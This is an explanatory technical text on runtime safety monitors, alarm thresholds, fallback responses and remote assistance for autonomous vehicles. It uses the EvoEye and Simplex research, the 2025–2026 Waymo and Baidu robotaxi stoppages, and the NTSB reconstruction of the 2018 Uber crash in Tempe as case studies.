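At a 5% false alarm rate, EvoEye beat the best alternative by 15.2 percentage points on the highway and 23.8 at the junction. That rate would mean frequent alarms in ordinary traffic. Each check took 6.26 milliseconds on a server CPU, while Apollo updates its commands every 50 to 100 milliseconds.

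The comparison is somewhat unfair to RSS. The test counts an alarm as false unless a collision follows within three seconds, but RSS is meant to flag a dangerously short gap even if the front car never brakes. The size of EvoEye's lead in the highway results is also uncertain, because they come from only three training runs, and its detection rate at the 5% setting had a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

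Requiring several alarms in a row filters out brief errors but misses more collisions. With a single alarm at the 5% setting, SelfOracle warned of 97% of the highway collisions and EvoEye of 81%. When the researchers required ten in a row, SelfOracle warned of 12% and EvoEye of 35%. With three in a row, among the collisions it detected, EvoEye warned an average of 2.3 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.5 seconds ahead at the junction. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in 2 seconds if it brakes hard (7 m/s²). Cheng and colleagues took the three-second horizon from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and they note that it doesn't guarantee enough time to prevent one.

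The researchers also trained versions that used only one module and compared them with the full four-module monitor on a score that reflects both missed dangers and false alarms. The version with only prediction signals did almost as well as the full monitor at the 5% setting and slightly better at 1%. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the car's predictions of where other road users will go.

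### Searching for the monitor's blind spots

EvoEye also searches for situations that its monitor misjudges. It picks an earlier simulated drive and either changes it slightly or tries something entirely different. It then runs the new drive and measures the average gap between the monitor's risk score and the right answer. Small changes become more likely where these errors are large or uneven, and less likely where the search has already tried many similar drives. After every ten new drives, the researchers retrain the monitor on everything collected so far.

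Five rounds of this raised the detection rate at the 5% setting from 47.0% to 53.9% on the highway, but only from 76.3% to 77.6% at the junction. Adding randomly chosen drives instead gave 51.2% on the highway and 74.5% at the junction. The search helped more with collisions that the original monitor had missed, where the share of dangerous moments detected rose from 25% to 40% on the highway and from 35% to 47% at the junction.

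All of this evidence comes from simulations of one driving system in two kinds of traffic situation. The training and test drives came from the same two kinds, so the results don't show how the monitor would handle a third. Cheng and colleagues say the monitor still needs testing on real driving data. The retraining happens before release, and the monitor doesn't change while the car is in use.

A developer can combine rule checks with learned anomaly detection, as in *Reasoning About Emergent Behaviors at Runtime*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine. The rules can cover the dangers engineers can define, and a learned monitor can look for the rest.

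### A simple checker for a complex controller

A monitor is useful only if something safe happens after an alarm. The Simplex architecture, which aviation also uses, builds this into the design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- **A high-performance controller** drives the car normally, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
- **A safe controller** is simple enough for engineers to verify.
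- **A runtime monitor** decides which of them is in charge.

The safe controller doesn't have to drive as well as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only needs a verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again. For a robotaxi, that might mean just braking in its lane. The monitor can return control to the complex controller once the car is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. This arrangement also suits end-to-end networks, because the monitor can check a proposed action without information about how the network produced it.

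The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its safe controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. The car needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor switches when an obstacle is 40 metres away, the car will hit it at more than 12 metres per second, even though the safe controller works as designed. Reachable sets can help find the last safe moment to switch.

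### When the checker shares the car's blind spot

If the perception software misses a parked van, the planner doesn't slow down, and a checker that uses the same list of objects won't detect the danger. It will calculate an infinite time to collision and a safe following distance, and will find that the planned path breaks no rule. Verifying the checker's logic doesn't help if its inputs are wrong. REDriver has the same problem, since Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate.

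This weakness matters in practice. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an obstacle, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian after changing how it classified her.

Their solution is to give the checker its own perception. It uses a geometric method, with no neural network, to find obstacles in the lidar data. It doesn't classify them, because a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. This makes the method simple enough for engineers to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the checker to detect it at a given distance. If the main system has missed an obstacle in the car's path, the checker brakes.

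In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as missed by the checker. The researchers inspected each case, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the checker splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that the checker had missed no obstacles. This is a good result, although many of the labels show the same vehicle in successive frames.

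The checker can also be too cautious, because it doesn't know which lane an obstacle is in. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the checker use lane markings detected by the main system. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee only if the borrowed information is independent of the part the checker protects. The checker therefore must not use anything that feeds into the main obstacle detector, since one error could then make both wrong.

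They tested this in CARLA by making the main system ignore a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without a checker and in no runs with a checker. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with the original checker, but in seven with the version that had lane information. In a separate simulation, the checker passed the obstacle's location to the planner so that the car could steer around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

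Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and that every obstacle stands still. Their guarantee therefore covers a van parked in the lane, but not a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. The same network also produces the lane markings and the main system's obstacle detections, so a fault in it could affect both at once.

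## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Most runtime monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold at which that score raises an alarm. With a low threshold the monitor misses fewer dangers, but the car also brakes more often for nothing. Five measures describe how well a monitor does:

- **Detection rate:** the share of dangerous cases in which the monitor raises an alarm.
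- **False alarm rate:** the share of safe cases in which it raises one.
- **Precision:** the share of alarms that are real.
- **Warning time:** the time between an alarm and the crash it warns of.
- **AUROC:** the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots detection rate against false alarm rate.

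For example, if two dangerous frames score 0.9 and 0.6 and three safe frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the dangerous frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 83%, while random scores would give about 50%.

AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it also reflects performance at thresholds nobody would use. In Cheng and colleagues' highway tests, time to collision had a slightly higher AUROC than RSS (71% against 69%) but detected fewer dangerous frames at false alarm rates of both 1% and 5%.

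### Why most alarms are false

A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate may sound good. But if only one frame in 100,000 is dangerous, 10 million frames give the following result:

1. 100 frames are dangerous, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
2. The other 9,999,900 frames are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm in about 500,000 of them.
3. Only 95 of roughly 500,000 alarms are real, or about one in 5,300.

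For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

Test data usually contain far more danger than real roads do, so precision, the share of alarms that are real, looks better in tests than it would on the road. In the highway tests, 2.7% of frames were dangerous, and about one in five of EvoEye's alarms was real at the 5% setting. If only one frame in 100,000 were dangerous, the same detection and false alarm rates would yield one real alarm in 10,600. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and recommends curves of precision against detection rate as a complement. Engineers still have to recalculate precision for how often danger occurs on real roads.

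### From frames to trips

At ten frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row filters out far fewer of these than it would if each frame were independent, because a shadow that triggers an alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next.

The table compares independent frames with frames in which a false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame. The overall false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases. Each unbroken run of alarms counts once.

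| Alarms in a row required | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, correlated frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 360 |
| 3 | 4 | 230 |
| 10 | Almost none | 48 |

Waiting for ten alarms also delays the response by 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 metres.

Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a running total that is less affected by a brief drop in the scores. In a simplified version, each frame adds its score minus a fixed allowance to the total, which can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 1, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 bring the total to 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.1. The alarm comes on the fourth frame, whereas a rule requiring three high scores in a row would restart its count after the third.

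Evaluators should count false alarms per trip or per hour, because that is how passengers experience them. *RAPT* (2026), which presents a monitor for humanoid robots, reports the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 0.5% per episode. For a robotaxi, that rate would mean a false alarm on one safe trip in 200.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted events on recorded drives with four end-to-end planners, treating each run of consecutive alarms as one event. An alarm event was false if no plan made during the run or in the next three seconds would have brought the car within a metre of another road user. The best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

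Those rates are much too high for a passenger service, but the researchers had only 50 minutes of test driving, too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes at least three hours without a false alarm to show that the rate is no higher than one an hour, and 3,000 hours to show that it is no higher than one per 1,000 hours.

### How early the alarm must come

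An alarm is useful only if the car still has time to act on it. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car needs a warning time of at least

t = L + v / 2b

where L is the delay before braking, v is the speed and b is the braking rate. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.0 seconds at 100 km/h. A monitor that looks only three seconds ahead, as EvoEye does, therefore can't guarantee such a stop at motorway speed.

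A monitor can have a good average warning time and still give some alarms too late. If it warns of 90 out of 100 crashes but 30 of the warnings leave too little time to brake, its useful detection rate is 60%. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, similarly argues that a monitor that ranks failures above successes still needs to be tested for false alarms, misses and usable warning time, with a threshold set on separate data.

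### Choosing a threshold by its consequences

The threshold with the highest detection rate can lead to the most crashes. Suppose that in a million hours of driving, a fleet meets 100 dangers that will each end in a crash unless the monitor intervenes, and that one in 5,000 needless stops causes a rear-end crash.

| Threshold | Dangers caught in time | Needless stops | Crashes not prevented | Crashes caused | Total crashes |
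|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 200 | 205 |
| Medium | 80 | 50,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| High | 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.2 | About 50 |

The medium threshold is best, and the low one is worse than having no monitor. If crashes from behind are milder, the developer can give them less weight, which favours a lower threshold.

A common shortcut is to pick the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, even though safe frames vastly outnumber dangerous ones. A threshold with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would score higher than one with rates of 50% and 0.001%, although only one in 5,300 of its alarms would be real, compared with about one in three at the other threshold.

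### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration limits false alarms using only a set of safe trips. Suppose a developer will accept a false alarm on at most 20% of safe trips. A 20% rate is far too high for a real service, but it keeps the example short.

1. Collect safe trips that played no part in building the monitor. Here there are nine.
2. Take the highest score from each trip and sort them: 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.34, 0.37, 0.41, 0.52, 0.66.
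3. Add one to the number of trips, multiply by the share that should pass without an alarm, and round up if necessary: 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. Use the eighth-smallest score, 0.52, as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

If the highest score from a new safe trip under the same conditions is ranked with the other nine from lowest to highest, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It causes an alarm only if it comes ninth or tenth, so the chance is 2 in 10. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers a false alarm at any point in the run and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Stricter limits need more data. To limit false alarms to one safe trip in 1,000, the developer needs at least 999 calibration trips.

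Using one score per trip also avoids treating correlated frames as independent evidence. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach simple but conservative, because a brief peak in one trip can raise the threshold for the whole of the next trip. Some researchers skip the "add one" correction. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this and treats its false alarm limit as approximate.

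The 20% is an average over all the sets of nine trips that the developer might have collected. About one set in five would give a threshold with a true false alarm rate above 30%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule that also limits the risk of an unlucky set. To keep the chance of a true false alarm rate above 20% below 5%, the developer would need at least 14 trips and would have to set the threshold at the highest score among them.

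*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) specifies that the guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar, safe trips. It doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect any danger, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. If the nine trips took place in dry weather, half of all safe trips in the first snow might exceed 0.52. A worn sensor could instead lower the scores in dangerous situations. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment among the reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use. This limitation is serious because the car most needs the monitor in unfamiliar conditions. The developer can recalibrate with snowy trips, but only after collecting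 them. A change in the car's own behaviour, such as a software update that makes it follow other cars more closely, can also shift the scores and require recalibration.

### Testing on new kinds of danger

Engineers should reserve some kinds of anomaly for the final test, without using them to train the monitor or choose its threshold. If they tune the monitor on sofas and ladders in the road and then test it on other sofas and ladders, they will learn little about how it will handle a loose horse, even if it does well.

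The same applies to places. Dario and colleagues never put images of one runway in both the training and validation sets, because such images are too similar. Xiong and colleagues likewise kept all simulated runs based on one scene together. *AutoAgent0* (2026) goes further by testing its driving monitor on 80 pairs of simulated routes that it had not used for calibration. Each pair has a familiar route and a version that tests generalisation, which makes the effect of unfamiliar conditions easier to see.

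### Safety gained and service lost

Dario and colleagues measure a monitor's effect with three numbers, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share in which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard is the share in which it accepts one, and availability cost is the share in which it rejects a correct output. Their runway detector got 202 of every 1,000 images wrong, and they tried three monitors on it:

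| Monitor | Errors caught per 1,000 images | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the aircraft's position and angle | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Check of image properties such as brightness | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Box monitor on internal signals | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The monitors mostly caught different errors, so combining them helped. But together they still missed half the errors and needlessly rejected almost a third of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this reduces availability too much for safety-critical use.

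The box monitor looks like the best of the three because it caught almost as many errors with far fewer needless rejections. On images with heavy artificial noise, however, it caught only 6% of the errors. The image-property check caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18% that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare.

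These measures also count every error equally. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which applies them to a car's perception, argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a misperception is hazardous. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what the car does, while missing a pedestrian can kill someone. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend testing the monitor as part of the whole system. One way is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor and count the crashes it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. They cite a study in which such simulations revealed safety violations that separate tests of the driving model had missed.

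### When a better score leaves more crashes

Xiong and colleagues' results show how counting crashes can change the ranking of monitors. They tested three monitors on UniAD, an end-to-end planner, in simulated near-crashes. One was a fixed rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the predicted paths of other road users. The other two were small neural networks, one using only the planner's internal signals and the other also using the predicted paths. The car braked to a standstill at the first alarm.

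| Monitor | AUROC | Collisions with a stationary object | Head-on collisions | Side collisions | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Fixed rule | 79.8% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| Network, internal signals only | 77.6% | 6.0% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 26.5% |
| Network, signals and paths | 87.2% | 0.6% | 55.6% | 14.8% | 23.7% |

The fixed rule had a slightly higher AUROC than the simpler network, but braking on the rule's alarms left more collisions. A likely reason is that AUROC does not score early alarms higher than late ones, while in a head-on conflict the gap closes quickly and the alarm has to come early.

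This reversal is only suggestive. The difference in AUROC is well within the margin of error, since the runs came from only 14 scenes. The simpler network's advantage also comes entirely from head-on conflicts, which made up a third of the average. If they made up less than about a fifth, with the other two types equally common, the fixed rule would have the lower collision rate. Developers therefore need to weight scenarios by how often they occur on the road and how badly people are likely to be hurt.

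Every scenario in the test was dangerous, so the test barely penalized needless braking. A monitor that kept the car parked would have done very well in the scenarios with a stationary object. To also measure the service lost to needless stops, testers would have to run the same monitors on many hours of ordinary driving and count every such stop against them.

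## Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car then does something safer than carrying on. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the cars braked to a stop. Stopping is one of six common responses, each of which is wrong in some situations. The driving times below are for a car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street.

| Response | Time needed | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
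| Slow down to 30 km/h | About 3 seconds | An obstacle is already too close |
| Switch to a backup system | Usually under a second | The backup has the same fault |
| Stop in the lane | About 4 seconds | Fast traffic, a train or an ambulance needs the space |
| Pull over | About 18 seconds if there is a space 200 metres ahead | The car can't detect what is beside or behind it |
| Ask a remote human | Usually seconds, sometimes many minutes | The danger is immediate, or the connection is down |
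| Hand over to a person in the car | Often 10 seconds or more | The person is not paying attention |

The best response depends on what still works. A robotaxi with one blurred camera can usually drive slowly to a parking space. If its main computer fails, the backup may only be able to follow the last safe path and brake. The car may therefore reach its minimal risk condition, or final stopped state, in a parking space, on the hard shoulder of a freeway or, as a last resort, in its current lane. Even pulling over can do harm. After a collision in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over.

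### Why stopping is not always safe

Suppose a robotaxi stops in the middle lane of a freeway. A driver approaching at 110 km/h can't see it until the van in front swerves away, when the robotaxi is only 50 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 46 of those 50 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the robotaxi at more than 100 km/h.

Stopping on a level crossing is especially dangerous because a train can't swerve and may need more than a kilometre to stop. In the United States, the warning lights normally start at least 20 seconds before the train arrives. A car that stops on the tracks and asks for remote help could easily use up that time. If the car instead keeps rolling at 10 km/h, it can clear a single track in about 5 seconds. It should wait until it is off the tracks to stop, and should not drive onto them unless there is room on the far side.

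A stopped car can also endanger people by blocking the road. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. San Francisco's fire department told a city hearing that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car.

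### What remote assistants can do

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its assistants can offer advice on problems such as an unusual road closure, but that the lorry follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. At the robotaxi company Zoox, assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors detect and view the car's planned actions. They can then assess the scene or suggest a path.

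Waymo's letter describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. Waymo has also built a tool for a car that has stopped in a high-speed lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained assistant can use it to prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. At that speed, the car takes 11 seconds to travel 10 metres. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

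Tesla allows its staff more control. According to its letter, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, but can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph. Remote driving could clear a blocked road sooner than waiting for someone to arrive, but it makes safety depend much more on the connection.

The typical one-way delay on Waymo's connection is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if the remote assistant were steering. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the wide variation in delay between companies. But when a car is already waiting for advice, the time the human takes to respond usually matters more. Waymo puts the total, including the human's decision,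 at "a matter of seconds" on average.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The company reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. All seven operators refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests the staff could handle.

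Remote assistants can also introduce errors. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. A car that needs help because it can't interpret a scene may have little way to tell that the advice is wrong. It is better able to reject bad advice when it can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the suggested path.

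### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car also asked a remote assistant to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

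In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- **12 noon:** The first signals went dark. For several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **3 p.m.:** Waymo began calling cars back to their depots because its own buildings were losing power.
- **5 p.m.:** Requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
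- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.
- **The next day:** Service resumed, except where the power was still off.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers had moved two.

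The surge also overwhelmed the phone line that Waymo runs for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. From July 2026, a state law required operators to connect emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports this view. Each car was following a cautious rule that had worked before, but the company let hundreds of cars continue driving after its assistants could no longer keep up.

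### When many cars raise the same alarm

Staffing levels based on ordinary days are enough only when cars need help at different times. A power cut, a flood or a lost data connection can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once.

Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants can handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, which makes 16 requests a minute, and the assistants keep up easily.

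In a power cut, each car sends one request for help per 10 minutes of driving. At first this makes 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can handle, so a queue forms. It stops growing when 400 cars are waiting, because the other 400 send only 40 requests a minute. Half the fleet is then stopped, and each car waits about 10 minutes for an answer. If each car sent a request only once per 25 minutes of driving, there would be 32 requests a minute, which the same 20 assistants could handle.

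Waymo staff can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the confirmations they request. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an internal alert. In December, Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge, so an earlier alert could have kept many cars off the road. At the city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. It did not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software.

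Clearing a jam can be harder than answering the requests. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may not find the right order.

Later stoppages had different causes. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, stalled Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco and trapped buses, according to a letter from the mayor quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several cars ran out of charge. On 18 November, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported another pause because of flooded streets. A fix for dark traffic signals would do little to prevent stoppages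 caused by crowds or floods, so operators also need a general rule, such as withdrawing cars whenever the number of waiting cars in an area passes a limit.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's ride service, stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

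Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. One passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours after his car stopped on an elevated road. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. His car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency help system responded.

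Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives the same cause and adds that losing contact triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

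If that explanation is right, the cars needed to be able to pull over on their own. Unlike in San Francisco, extra assistants would not have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them. Waymo, Zoox and Aurora all say their vehicles can pull over without a connection. A draft Chinese safety standard, finished in June 2026, would require a car to rely on its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Developers can test this ability before release by cutting the connection to many simulated cars at once, including some on bridges and in fast lanes.

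The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors. China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisations were back in force. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August.

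### Handing over to a person in the car

When a Level 3 system issues a takeover request, the person in the driver's seat has to notice it, look up, take the controls and work out what is happening on the road. Someone who has been reading may have their hands on the wheel before they understand the danger.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control in a simulator at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. A system that allowed only the median time would give half of its drivers too little time. Times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, and a car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

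People respond faster in an emergency. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 129 studies, many of them involving urgent situations, and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. A driver who responds quickly may still drive poorly at first. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

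Real drivers may do worse than people in experiments, who are usually awake and expect a request to take over at some point. A person with nothing to do for hours may stop paying attention, as the safety driver did before Uber's fatal crash in 2018. A louder alarm may wake drivers, but they still have to work out where the other cars are.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins stopping by itself. At 110 km/h the car travels about 300 metres in that time, and it has to drive safely throughout. Handing control to the driver therefore suits problems the car can predict, such as the end of its design domain a kilometre ahead. If its perception fails suddenly, the car needs a backup that can bring it to a stop without the driver's help.

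## Investigating accidents

When tests, monitors and fallbacks fail to prevent a crash, investigators have to work out why. In the United States, they may come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for causes and issues recommendations, or from NHTSA, which can also order a manufacturer to fix a defect. The company usually investigates too, and it holds most of the data.

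An investigation has five main steps:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Investigators secure recordings from the car, the company's servers and any remote assistants before anyone overwrites them. They also note the exact software version, because an update could change the behaviour they are trying to explain.
2. **Reconstruct the sequence.** They put all the records on one clock and check them against each other and the physical evidence.
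3. **Rerun the crash with one factor changed.** For example, they simulate the same crash but let the car brake a second earlier. If it no longer hits anyone, the delay mattered.
4. **Look for organisational causes.** They ask why the company put the car on the road with this fault and why nobody had noticed it.
5. **Disclose the findings.** Regulators need the whole sequence, including the parts that embarrass the company, and other developers need enough detail to check their own cars.

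### What the car records

An event data recorder, usually part of a car's airbag controller, saves a few seconds of data such as speed, braking and accelerator position in a crash, which can settle basic disputes. After a Tesla crashed in Texas in April 2021, police believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021). Home security footage showed the owner getting into that seat. Using the recorder and damage to the steering wheel, the NTSB later found that both front seats were occupied at the time of the crash and that the car had reached 67 mph in the five seconds before it.

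Such a recorder doesn't show what the driving software detected or planned. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA therefore asks for much more than recorder data, including video, logs from the network that links the car's electronic units, and renderings of the path the system planned to take.

The length of the recording matters too. For years, US rules required event data recorders to cover only the five seconds before a crash. In 2024, NHTSA decided to extend this to 20 seconds. In Uber's fatal 2018 crash, the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a five-second recording would have missed the moment of detection.

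### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber gave investigators data from the whole 39-minute drive on public roads, from which NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

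| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
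| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Starts a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

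The system reported no sensor failures. The radar first detected the woman 107 metres away, when braking at less than 2 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. Even 2.6 seconds before impact, braking at about 4 metres per second squared would have been enough.

The fault was in how the software used the detections. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded its record of the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that the woman was crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

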